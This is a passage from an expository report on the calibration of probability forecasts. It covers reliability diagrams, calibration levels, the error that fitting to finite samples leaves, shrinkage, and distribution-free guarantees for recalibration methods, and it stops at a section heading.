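# How well calibrated a forecast can be when it is fit to finite data, and how to decide what is good enough

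## What it means for a forecast to be calibrated

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a person or model assigns to an event before the outcome is known. Weather services forecast the probability of rain, and doctors use the probability that a tumour is malignant. For a yes-or-no event, the outcome Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Meteorologists call this property reliability. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported that American weather forecasters could achieve it when they used their own judgement to set the probabilities.

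Many forecasts now come from a model. Write X for what the model takes in about a case (today's air pressure, say, or a patient's age) and f for the model, so that f(X) is the forecast. Perfect calibration is the condition

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The left-hand side is the average outcome among all cases that receive the same forecast. Since Y is either 0 or 1, this average is the share of those cases in which the event happens. The condition must hold for every forecast value the model uses, and it applies to the whole population of cases the model is meant for, including those nobody has recorded yet.

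Here is one year in the life of an invented forecaster.

| Forecast of rain | True frequency of rain at that forecast | Days in the year | Wet days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| 30% | 30% | 100 | 34 | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| 70% | 70% | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 15 | 14 | 93% |

### Population, sample and single case

The second column of the table is the calibration function, which is the true frequency of the event in the population at each forecast. It equals the forecast in every row, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A checker can't see that column, only the observed frequencies in the last one, which differ from the forecasts in all five rows, by up to five percentage points, through chance alone. If the days are independent, the number of wet days among 40 with a true frequency of 70% has a standard deviation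 of about 3, so anything from 25 to 31 would be unremarkable. Neither a gap nor a close match between forecast and observed frequency therefore proves whether a forecaster is calibrated.

Neither column contains the true probability of rain on one particular Tuesday, and there may be no such thing. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The number presumably came from the frequency of the disease among women with the same faulty gene. Doctors who also grouped women by age or family history would have arrived at another number, and the data do not determine which group is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Adding more detail does not obviously solve it, because each detail shrinks the group, until it contains only the patient.

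Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, extends the point to dice and roulette wheels. On this view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a choice of what to look at and a rule for turning it into a number. A casino treats all the pockets of a roulette wheel as equally likely, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that made better predictions for the same wheels. In practice, two forecasters can give different probabilities for the same day and both be calibrated, which one can accept without accepting all of Höltgen's view. Dawid describes how their forecasts are related if each makes full use of the information available to them and one has more of it. On the days when the less informed forecaster announces 40%, the other's forecasts vary but average 40% in the long run. Calibration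 compares forecasts with outcomes, so it doesn't require assuming that single cases have true probabilities.

Models that perform well on average can give the same person very different forecasts. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied the training sample, the type of model, the definitions of the predictors and the hospital that supplied the data, and applied every model to the same 100 patients. Even with 10,000 training cases per model, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while average performance across the group stayed good. Some of this spread reflects real differences between populations, since some models used training data from Rome or Malmö and all the test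 patients came from Leuven. A hundred patients are also too few to establish that any one of the models was well calibrated. Still, the experiment makes it hard to read "your risk is 23%" as a measured property of the patient, like her blood pressure.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose it rains on half of all days. Dawid imagines one forecaster who ignores the weather and announces 50% every evening, and another who has a crystal ball and announces either 0% or 100%, always correctly. Both are perfectly calibrated. The first announces the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, which meteorologists call climatology. For the climate in the table above, the base-rate forecast would be 32% every day. It would pass any fair check of calibration, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

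The base-rate forecast lacks sharpness. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) define sharpness as the concentration of the forecasts. A forecast is sharper when it gives most of its probability to a narrower range of outcomes, so for a yes-or-no event, sharp forecasts lie near 0 or 1. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts and can be computed before any outcomes are known. It has no value by itself, because anyone can produce sharp forecasts by announcing 0 or 1 at random. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, a rule that later work has largely adopted.

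The rule is a good one because, among perfectly calibrated forecasters, the one whose forecasts vary most has the smallest expected squared error. The expected squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.162 for the forecaster in the rain table and 0.217 for a colleague who announces 32% every day. The difference, 0.055, is the variance of the first forecaster's probabilities. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives the general result that, for perfectly calibrated forecasts, minimizing the expected loss is equivalent to maximizing sharpness.

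Calibration is easier to repair than resolution, the ability of forecasts to separate cases that turn out differently. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can in principle always restore calibration after the fact, but cannot improve resolution. In practice, the correction has to be estimated from a finite record, so it may not restore calibration fully.

### Reliability diagrams

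Analysts usually show calibration with a reliability diagram, called a calibration plot in medical papers. They sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plot the observed frequency of the event in each bin against the average forecast there. The points for a perfectly reliable system lie on the diagonal, as the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* explains. Some analysts draw a smooth curve instead of binned points. The plot usually comes with a histogram showing how much the forecasts vary, which is needed because the base-rate forecast, which never varies, also appears as a point on the diagonal.

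Overconfident forecasts are too extreme. Days with a 90% forecast might be wet 75% of the time and days with a 10% forecast 25% of the time, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal, lying above it on the left and below it on the right. Underconfident forecasts stay too close to the base rate, which makes the curve steeper than the diagonal. Overforecasting is a separate fault in which the probabilities are too high more or less throughout, so the whole curve lies below the diagonal. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts at 399 stations during 2024, reports a system that was sharper than the raw weather model behind it but still overforecast at probabilities above 5%.

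The faults can also occur together. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for coronary artery disease built on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres. When others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its predicted risks were too high overall and too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63 (a slope below 1 means that forecasts are too extreme).

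The points on a reliability diagram scatter around the diagonal even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because they show frequencies observed in a finite sample. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) draw a consistency band around the diagonal that covers 90% of the curves calibrated forecasts would produce by chance. They examined four sets of daily solar-flare forecasts. The curve for the American weather agency's forecasts stayed mostly inside the band, while the curves for those from the Royal Observatory of Belgium and Trinity College Dublin strayed further than chance would readily explain.

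### Forecasts of quantities

Wind speed is a continuous quantity, so a forecast of it gives an interval or a whole probability distribution. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated level. About 90% of outcomes should fall inside 90% intervals.

The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks every level at once. The PIT value is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If a forecast gave a 20% probability to wind speeds of 5 metres per second or less, and the wind then blew at exactly 5, the PIT value is 0.2. When forecasts of a continuous quantity are calibrated, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on, so the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A central 90% interval contains the outcome when the PIT value lies between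 0.05 and 0.95, so evenly spread PIT values imply correct coverage, as Gneiting and Resin (2021) note in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*.

A histogram of PIT values can show how forecasts are miscalibrated. A U shape often means that the distributions are too narrow, or overconfident. A hump means that they are too wide, and a slope means that they are biased. Checking coverage at only one level can miss these faults. Gneiting and colleagues checked 5,136 two-hour forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind farm, on the Oregon-Washington border. The 90% intervals of a standard time-series method captured 90.4% of the outcomes, but its 50% intervals captured 55.6%.

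The base-rate problem also applies here. In a simulation, Gneiting and colleagues drew the state of the atmosphere from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, also with variance 1. One forecaster knew the state. Another ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 rounds, the 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes for the first forecaster and 90.7% for the second, but their average widths were 3.29 and 4.65.

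A third forecaster in the same simulation chose at random among a forecast centred too high, one centred too low and one too wide. Every forecast was wrong, but the errors nearly cancelled, and the 90% intervals contained 89.5% of outcomes. For quantities, an even PIT histogram is therefore a weaker condition than perfect calibration, which requires outcomes to follow the stated distribution among all cases given that distribution. Gneiting and Resin explain that the two conditions are equivalent for yes-or-no events.

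### Four levels of calibration

In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, the medical statisticians Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) sorted the different requirements that people call calibration into levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average forecast equals the overall frequency of the event |
| Weak | In addition, the forecasts are on the whole neither too extreme nor too moderate (calibration slope of 1) |
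| Moderate | Among cases with the same forecast, the event happens with that frequency |
| Strong | Among cases with the same value of every predictor, the event happens with the forecast frequency |

Perfect calibration, E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), is the moderate level holding exactly.

The result of a calibration check depends on which data it uses. The modeller builds the model from the fitting sample and tests it on the validation sample, a separate set of cases used only for that purpose. (Machine-learning researchers call these the training set and the test set, and often use "validation set" for data on which they tune the model.) A logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes in medicine, automatically satisfies the weak level on its own fitting sample if it is estimated by the standard method, so passing there is not evidence that the model is well calibrated. The weak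 level also does not guarantee the moderate one. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients and fitted a model that misjudged the shape of one predictor's effect. Its calibration slope was perfect, but its calibration curve departed from the diagonal.

To see how strong calibration differs from moderate calibration, suppose a model predicts complications after an operation from whether the patient has high blood pressure and whether they have diabetes.

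| Patients | Number | Forecast | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 400 | 5% | 5% |
| High blood pressure only | 250 | 20% | 10% |
| Diabetes only | 250 | 20% | 30% |
| Both conditions | 100 | 50% | 50% |

Of the 500 patients with a forecast of 20%, 100 have a complication, 25 from the first group and 75 from the second. That is 20%, so the model meets the moderate level. It fails the strong level because its inputs distinguish the two groups, but it gives both the same forecast, which is too high for the first and too low for the second. At a hospital where 400 of those 500 patients had diabetes, 26% would have a complication, and the model would fail the moderate level too.

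Now suppose the model used only a count of conditions (none, one or two) and issued the same forecasts to the original patients. It would then meet the strong level of calibration. Strong calibration is relative to the predictors in the model, as Van Calster and colleagues stress, so even a model that attained it would not give each patient's true risk.

Even so, they call the strong level utopian. To reach it, a modeller would need the right mathematical form for the model, including every curved effect and every interaction between predictors, as well as unbiased coefficients and predictors free of troublesome measurement error. Only an infinitely large dataset could reveal such a model, if one exists. In one simulation, they gave the model the right form in advance and used four predictors with three values each, which makes 81 possible kinds of patient. When they fitted the model on 10,000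 patients and checked it on another 10,000, the observed frequencies for the 81 kinds still did not match the forecasts. Near-perfect agreement required ten million patients in each sample. With a continuous predictor such as age, almost every patient is the only one of their kind, so nobody can run the check.

Aiming for the strong level can also be harmful, because it tempts modellers to build complicated models that fit the noise in their sample. Van Calster and colleagues recommend aiming for the moderate level, and they prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are no worse than treating everyone or treating no one. In the medical literature, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues use "perfect" for the strong level, so when they call perfect calibration utopian, they are not ruling out the equality between forecast and frequency that defines it in this report. This leaves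 open whether a model built from a finite sample can reach that equality.

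## Why fitting to a finite sample leaves a calibration error

The simplest forecasting model has no predictors. For example, an engineer at a factory can forecast the probability that a new component will fail inspection by using the fraction of past components that failed. Suppose the true failure frequency is 0.30 and the fitting sample holds 100 independent components. Every new component gets the same forecast, so the calibration function has a single value, 0.30, and the calibration error is the distance between 0.30 and the failure frequency in the sample.

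That observed frequency varies from sample to sample. Its standard deviation, or standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true frequency p and n cases, which here is √(0.30 × 0.70/100) ≈ 0.046. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the centre is about 0.80 standard deviations, so the engineer's forecast will miss the true frequency by about 0.037 on average. It is exactly right only if the sample contains 30 failures, which has a binomial probability of about 9%.

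With 10,000 components, the forecast's typical miss falls tenfold, to 0.0037, but the chance that it is exactly calibrated also falls, to just under 1%. Most of the probability lies on counts from 21 to 39 in the small sample and from about 2,910 to 3,090 in the large one. The larger range contains about ten times as many counts, so each is about a tenth as likely.

### The price of sharper forecasts

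Giving every component the same forecast doesn't help anyone decide which ones to inspect first. To get sharper forecasts, the engineer could sort the components by supplier and use each supplier's own failure frequency. With K suppliers and equal numbers from each, each frequency is estimated from n/K cases, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)K/n), where p is now that supplier's true frequency. The typical error grows in proportion to √(K/n). If the true frequencies are all near 0.30, then 10,000 components from 25 suppliers give a typical error of 0.018. With 100 suppliers it is 0.037, the same as with only 100 components in one group.

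Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, study how many groups to use when recalibrating a score that already ranks the cases. They sort n cases by score, divide them into K groups of equal size, and use the observed frequency in each group as the forecast. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their upper bound on the average squared calibration error grows like K/n. Grouping also loses sharpness, because cases with different probabilities receive the same forecast. If the true frequency doesn't change too abruptly along the score, the bound on this loss falls like 1/K². The sum of the two bounds is smallest when K is proportional to the cube root of n.

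Direct calculation in a simple example gives the same answer. Suppose 1,000 cases have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score ranks them perfectly.

| Groups | Cases in each | Squared calibration error | Squared error from lost sharpness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0833 | 0.0836 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.0009 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
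| 20 | 50 | 0.0033 | 0.0002 | 0.0035 |

The best of these is ten groups, the cube root of 1,000. Using a single group gives by far the smallest calibration error, but its forecasts are also much worse than the others. Getting useful forecasts therefore means accepting more calibration error than the minimum.

### Why extreme forecasts are usually too extreme

So far the forecasts have been as likely to be too high as too low. But when there are many small groups, the highest forecasts tend to be too high and the lowest too low. Suppose a very large number of groups have true frequencies spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the modeller sees ten cases from each and uses the observed frequency as the forecast. In some groups the event happens all ten times, so the forecast is 100%. Some of these groups have a true frequency close to 1, but others have a frequency of 0.9 or 0.8 and had a run of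 events by chance. The average true frequency of all the groups with a 100% forecast is 11/12, or about 92%. Among groups where the event never happened, the forecast is 0% but the average true frequency is 1/12, or about 8%.

A group with x events out of ten gets a forecast of x/10, but the average true frequency of such groups is (x + 1)/12. The calibration function is therefore flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. The highest forecasts go disproportionately to groups that happened to have more events than their true frequency implies, and this excess does not carry over to new cases.

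In this example, the forecast for a single group is off by about 0.10 on average. Among all groups with the same forecast, some of the errors cancel, so the average gap between forecast and frequency is only 0.045. With m cases per group, the gap at a forecast f is |2f − 1|/(m + 2). This gap shrinks like K/n, faster than the error for a single group, but it is always in the direction of overconfidence.

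In regression, the same problem affects the coefficients. A logistic regression multiplies each predictor by a coefficient and adds the results to get the log-odds of the event (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it doesn't). The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. These coefficients partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, which statisticians call overfitting. Van Calster and colleagues show how large this effect can be in a simulation with 81 kinds of patient, where the true coefficients were 0.21, 0.37, 0.64 and 0.77.

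| Patients in the fitting sample | Fitted coefficients | Calibration slope in large new samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.12, 0.74, 0.23, 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.17, 0.38, 0.59, 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 10 million | 0.21, 0.37, 0.64, 0.77 | 1.00 |

Each row is a single random draw, so another sample of 100 would have given different coefficients and a different slope.

Errors in the coefficients, in either direction, add variation to the forecasts. The forecasts therefore come out too extreme even though, in the first row, two coefficients are too small, one is too large and one has the wrong sign. Suppose the true log-odds have a variance of 1 across patients, and the errors in the coefficients add unrelated variation with a variance of 0.25. The fitted log-odds then have a variance of 1.25, of which only 1/1.25, or 80%, comes from true differences between patients. Patients whose fitted log-odds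 are 2 units above average have true log-odds that are, on average, only about 1.6 units above it. The calibration slope is about 0.8, even though no coefficient is biased.

### Shrinkage

The remedy is to multiply the coefficients by a number below 1, the shrinkage factor, and then adjust the constant term so that the average forecast stays right. A common estimate of the factor is

(χ² − d)/χ²,

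where d is the number of predictors. The model chi-square, χ², is twice the amount by which the predictors raise the log-likelihood of the fitting sample above that of the base-rate forecast. A useless predictor raises χ² by about 1 on average through chance alone, so d is roughly the part of χ² that comes from fitting noise, and the formula gives the share that is left.

With 10 predictors and a χ² of 50, the factor is 0.8. If the event happens in about half of all cases, this changes a 90% forecast to 85%. In a sample ten times as large, noise would still contribute about 10 to χ², but the predictors' real contribution would grow from 40 to 400, and the factor would be 0.98. Overfitting therefore decreases as the sample grows, provided the modeller doesn't use the extra data to justify adding predictors.

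The formula is only an approximation. *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression* (Pate, Martin and Riley, 2026) compared the formula's factor with the one that would have produced a slope of 1, in about 14,000 simulated settings with 250 samples each. It grouped the settings by the C-statistic, the chance that a random case with the event has a higher forecast than a random case without it. In the middle 95% of settings in each group, the formula's factor was too high by 0.005 to 0.387 for fairly strong models (C between 0.80 and 0.85) and too low by 0.007 to 0.580 for weak ones (C between 0.60 and 0.65). The errors became smaller as samples grew.

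Pate and colleagues prefer the bootstrap. The modeller draws new samples from the fitting sample with replacement, refits the model on each, measures each refitted model's calibration slope on the original sample, and uses the average slope as the factor. The median size of the bias was 0.007, against 0.032 for the formula. But the bootstrap can fail when there are many weak predictors. Park and Lee (2026) prove this for normally distributed predictors in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*. As the information in the predictors approaches zero, the correct factor goes to 0, while the bootstrap factor stays near one half. Roughly, this is because the bootstrap treats chance patterns in the original sample as real and adds a similar amount of new noise, so half of the variation appears genuine.

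The modeller also has to estimate the shrinkage from the same sample that caused the overfitting. Pate and colleagues cite the statistician Hans van Houwelingen's observation that estimates of shrinkage tend to be negatively correlated with the shrinkage needed. This makes sense, because a sample with unusually strong accidental patterns has a high χ², which makes the model look as if it needs little correction. Shrinkage improves calibration on average over many samples, but it may not do so for the one sample the modeller has.

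The calibration slope can vary widely from sample to sample. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, simulated an event with a frequency of 10% and models with a C-statistic of 0.7, fit without shrinkage. They chose each sample size so that the median calibration slope would be 0.9, a common target in medicine. About 73% of the models with 12 predictors had a slope between 0.85 and 1.15, but only 54% of those with four predictors did. A model with fewer predictors reaches the target with fewer patients, so its slope varies more between samples. Getting 80% of the four-predictor models into that range required 2.7 times as many patients.

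### Overconfidence in a correct model

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove that logistic regression gives overconfident forecasts even when the model has exactly the right form and there are far more cases than predictors. Overconfidence is therefore not limited to models with enough parameters to memorize their data, which machine-learning researchers often blame for it. The proof assumes normally distributed predictors and ordinary fitting without shrinkage, and lets the number of predictors d and the number of cases n grow together at a fixed, small ratio. In that limit, every forecast above 50% is too high, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, and every forecast below 50% is too low. Simulations in the paper with 100 predictors and 400 to 10,000 cases agreed closely with the theory.

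Not every fitted logistic regression is overconfident. Bai and colleagues note that if the number of predictors, d, stays fixed while the sample size, n, grows, the error at a given forecast shrinks like 1/√n and is about equally likely to have either sign. Ignoring constants, the systematic part of the error, d/n, is larger than the random part, 1/√n, only when d exceeds √n. Random error is therefore the larger concern for a hospital with four predictors and 10,000 patients, while systematic overconfidence is the larger concern for a company with 1,000 predictors and 10,000 customers. The direction of the systematic error can also change with the type of model. Bai and colleagues constructed an artificial alternative to the logistic curve for which forecasts between 50% and 51% came out slightly too cautious.

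*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) describes the correction such a model needs. The vector of fitted coefficients points in a somewhat different direction from the vector of true ones, and the wider the angle between them, the further the modeller must pull the forecasts towards an uninformative forecast. A modeller who knew the angle exactly could make the forecasts exactly calibrated. But knowing it requires the true coefficients, and with an estimated angle the calibration error goes to zero only as the amount of data grows without limit.

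### Errors that more data does not remove

All of these errors are sampling errors, which shrink as the fitting sample grows. A model with the wrong form has another error that doesn't. Suppose that 10% of a plant's pumps fail within a year if they are in good order, if they only run hot, or if they only vibrate, but that 50% fail if they do both. The four kinds of pump are equally common. An engineer fits a logistic regression with one coefficient for heat and one for vibration, and no term for the combination. With unlimited data, the model would settle on these forecasts:

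| Pump | Forecast | True frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Neither hot nor vibrating | 4.2% | 10% |
| Hot only | 15.8% | 10% |
| Vibrating only | 15.8% | 10% |
| Both | 44.2% | 50% |

Every forecast is wrong by 5.8 percentage points, and fitting the model to data from a million more pumps would not change that. Shrinkage would not help either, because with so much data the shrinkage factor is 1. The average forecast equals the overall failure rate of 20%, and the calibration slope is exactly 1, so the model is weakly but not moderately calibrated.

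The engineer can remove the error by adding a term for pumps that both run hot and vibrate. The model then has four free numbers for four kinds of pump, so it reproduces the observed frequency in each. The K-group calculation therefore applies with K = 4. With 10,000 pumps, the typical error is about 0.006, a tenth of the error from the wrong form. With 100 pumps it is about 0.056, nearly as large as the error the extra term removes, and the engineer often couldn't tell from such a small sample that the term was needed.

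Real models have many possible curves and interactions, so a modeller usually has some of both errors and can often reduce one only by increasing the other. Observed group frequencies are a partial exception, because they approach the true frequencies as the sample grows, whatever groups the modeller chooses. A poor choice of groups makes the forecasts less sharp but leaves no permanent calibration error. In a regression, a calibration error can remain however large the sample, because the forecasts must follow the curve the modeller has chosen.

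### What exactly is impossible

Jessica (2024) discusses the statement that no model fit to finite data can achieve perfect calibration in *Statistical factuality versus practicality versus poetry*, a blog post about statistical writing. A colleague objected to the statement, partly because calibration error can vanish as the sample grows. That doesn't refute the statement, which is about finite samples. But if the statement is meant to hold without exception, it is false for other reasons.

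A model fit to a finite sample can be perfectly calibrated by luck. If the true failure rate is 30%, an engineer with 100 components has a 9% chance of seeing exactly 30 failures and getting a perfectly calibrated model, but can't know that this has happened. A model can also be perfectly calibrated when outcomes are deterministic. If every component from one supplier fails and none from another does, the failure probability p is 1 for the first supplier and 0 for the second. Then p(1 − p) is zero for both, and a single component from each is enough to give exactly calibrated forecasts.

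Prior knowledge can also make exact calibration likely. Suppose a plant breeder knows from the laws of inheritance that a trait will appear in either a quarter or a half of the offspring of a cross, but not which. The breeder grows 100 offspring and picks whichever fraction is closer to the observed frequency. This choice is right more than 99% of the time, and in this case more data does make exact calibration more likely.

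Without such knowledge, exact calibration cannot be guaranteed, as the one-group case shows. A sample of n cases contains between 0 and n events, so a rule that turns the count into a forecast can produce at most n + 1 different forecasts. The true frequency could be any number between 0 and 1, and if it is not one of those forecasts, the rule has no chance of matching it exactly. The engineer had a 9% chance only because 0.30 is a whole number of hundredths. If the true frequency were 0.3037, no sample of 100 cases could have exactly that frequency. For arbitrary data, a method can be guaranteed to have only a small error with high probability, and distribution-free theorems establish how small.

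Data can't confirm exact calibration either. If the forecast is 0.30 and the true frequency is 0.301, a validation sample would need about 840,000 cases before the gap amounted to two standard errors, and a sample of any size would be too small to detect some gaps. Even if an event never happens, 1,000 cases without it are still compatible with a true frequency of up to about 0.3%. An estimate of calibration error can't establish whether a forecast is exactly calibrated, because a perfect forecaster usually has a positive estimated error too, as *ProbabilityBench* (2026) found at every sample size it tested. A large enough gap between forecasts and outcomes can still be strong evidence that a model is miscalibrated.

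## What a fitting method can guarantee

A modeller can't be sure of exact calibration, but some fitting methods come with a proof that the calibration error is probably below a stated size. The most useful proofs are distribution-free, meaning they hold however the predictors relate to the outcome and whatever other process generated the data, as long as the cases are independent draws from one population.

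Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, show that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it sorts cases into groups and gives each case the true event frequency of its group. Calibration therefore requires choosing the groups and estimating their frequencies. Many models already group cases reasonably well, because the event is more common among cases with high scores than among cases with low ones, even when the scores are poor estimates of probability. Histogram binning, isotonic regression and Platt scaling leave such a model unchanged and use n further cases with recorded outcomes to turn its scores into better forecasts.

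### Histogram binning

Histogram binning, the grouping method from the previous section, divides the n cases by score into B bins of equal size and gives a new case the observed frequency of its bin.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove that with probability at least 1 − α, every forecast the method can issue lies within

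ε = √( log(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

of the true frequency among cases that receive it. The logarithm is natural, and ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of m independent yes-or-no outcomes misses the true frequency by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2mε²). Setting this probability to α/B for each bin keeps the chance of a miss in any of the B bins below α, and solving for ε gives the formula. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between forecast and true frequency, cannot exceed the largest gap, so ε limits it too.

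With 1,000 cases, 10 bins and α = 0.1, the guaranteed margin is √(5.30/198), or 0.164. For a forecast of 30%, the true frequency would then be between about 14% and 46%.

The typical error is much smaller. If the true frequencies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ECE averages about 0.031, a fifth of the guaranteed margin. Much of the difference is because the guarantee applies to the worst of the ten bins and must hold in 90% of samples. In this example, the largest of the ten gaps exceeds 0.11 in about one sample in ten. The rest is because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the least favourable frequency, 50%, in every bin, and is somewhat loose even at that frequency.

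The formula also gives the number of cases a modeller needs for a chosen margin, again with 90% probability:

| Margin for every forecast | 1 bin | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 2,700 | 6,000 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 10,600 | 24,000 |
| 0.02 | 3,700 | 66,000 | 150,000 |

A single bin is the cheapest to certify, but it gives every case the base rate.

Gupta and colleagues use an inequality that accounts for the observed variance in each bin, which gives a narrower margin than Hoeffding's for rare events. If one of ten bins holds 1,000 cases and the event happened in 1% of them, the margin is 0.028, compared with 0.051 from Hoeffding's. The narrower margin is still nearly three times the forecast of 0.01.

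Histogram binning uses the same cases to place the bin boundaries and to estimate the frequencies. Earlier proofs required the modeller to split the data between the two tasks, so the guarantees needed more cases. Suppose the modeller uses ten bins and wants a 90% chance that a new case's forecast is within 0.1 of the true frequency. Gupta and Ramdas calculate that this took about 17,500 cases under the earlier theory and takes 1,500 under theirs. They show that once the boundary scores are fixed, the cases between two boundaries behave like fresh independent draws from that range. With B bins, the modeller therefore needs to set aside only the B − 1 cases that lie on the boundaries. When they used the method to predict defaults in a set of 30,000 credit-card records, 500 cases were enough.

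### Isotonic regression

In isotonic regression, the data determine the number of bins and their widths. The modeller sorts the cases by score and finds the forecasts that minimise squared error without ever falling as the score rises. Suppose six cases, in order of score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Each case's forecast starts out equal to its outcome. The second forecast is higher than the third, so the modeller pools those two cases and gives both their average outcome, 1/2. This is still higher than the fourth forecast, so the modeller pools all three cases at 1/3. The forecasts are now 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, which never fall.

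Each step of the result is an observed frequency, as in binning, but some steps may come from very few cases. Here the forecast of 0% comes from one case and the forecast of 100% from two, so both are likely too extreme. In the credit-card data, Gupta and Ramdas found that isotonic regression was accurate for most cases but much less accurate on steps with few cases.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of isotonic regression is at most

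(30 + 2√(2 log(2/δ)))/√n.

This formula bounds the cutoff calibration error, which is never larger than the ECE because errors of opposite sign within a range of forecasts can cancel. For δ = 0.1 the numerator is 34.9, so to guarantee an error of at most 0.05, √n must be 34.9/0.05 = 698, or about 487,000 cases. With fewer than about 1,200 cases, the bound is above 1, the largest possible error.

Ten-bin histogram binning needs 10,600 cases to certify 0.05 on a stricter measure. Isotonic regression needs 46 times as many for its guarantee, but this doesn't show that it needs that much more data to work equally well, because the proof uses general-purpose inequalities with large constants. Isotonic forecasts never fall as the score rises, so each range of forecasts corresponds to a range of scores. The proof therefore only has to show that the sample resembles the population over every range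 of scores at once. For a single bin, Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.22/√n at the same level of confidence. The bound for isotonic regression shrinks at the same rate but is nearly 30 times as large. It holds even if the true frequency doesn't rise with the score.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead of steps. It is a logistic regression with the score s as its only predictor, so the forecast is

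1/(1 + exp(−(a + bs))),

and the modeller estimates a and b by maximum likelihood. Temperature scaling, a common variant for neural networks, divides the log-odds by a single fitted number.

A scaling method that estimates only two numbers has a small sampling error. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) compares how many cases scaling and histogram binning need to reach a calibration error of ε. The number grows like 1/ε² for scaling and like B/ε² for binning with B bins, so binning with 10 bins needs roughly ten times as many cases. But the figure for scaling assumes that some curve of the chosen form is well calibrated.

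If none is, the error remains no matter how large the sample is. In the previous section's pump example, if the score counted a pump's warning signs (running hot and vibrating), Platt scaling would give the same forecasts as the engineer's regression, all wrong by 5.8 percentage points even with unlimited data. Rossellini and colleagues construct another case, with four equally common scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, in which the best-fitting logistic curve for the whole population is still miscalibrated.

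Similar errors seem to occur in practice. Kumar and colleagues applied Platt scaling to a neural network that classifies photographs, using 20,000 images from ImageNet. They measured a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, the number used in earlier work. With finer bins, they found that the error was at least twice as large.

They propose a hybrid that combines some advantages of both approaches. The modeller fits a curve, sorts the cases into bins by its output, and forecasts the average height of the curve in each bin, whereas histogram binning forecasts the average outcome. The curve's heights within a bin vary less than the outcomes, which are all 0 or 1, so their average is more precise. Apart from logarithmic factors, about B + 1/ε² cases are enough to keep the squared calibration error below ε² plus twice that of the best curve in the family. The guarantee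 is therefore weak if even the best curve is poorly calibrated. In the credit-card data, the hybrid was close to the best method with 1,000 cases, but histogram binning did better with 7,000. This is consistent with an approximately correct curve helping most when data are scarce.

### Why a smooth curve has no distribution-free guarantee

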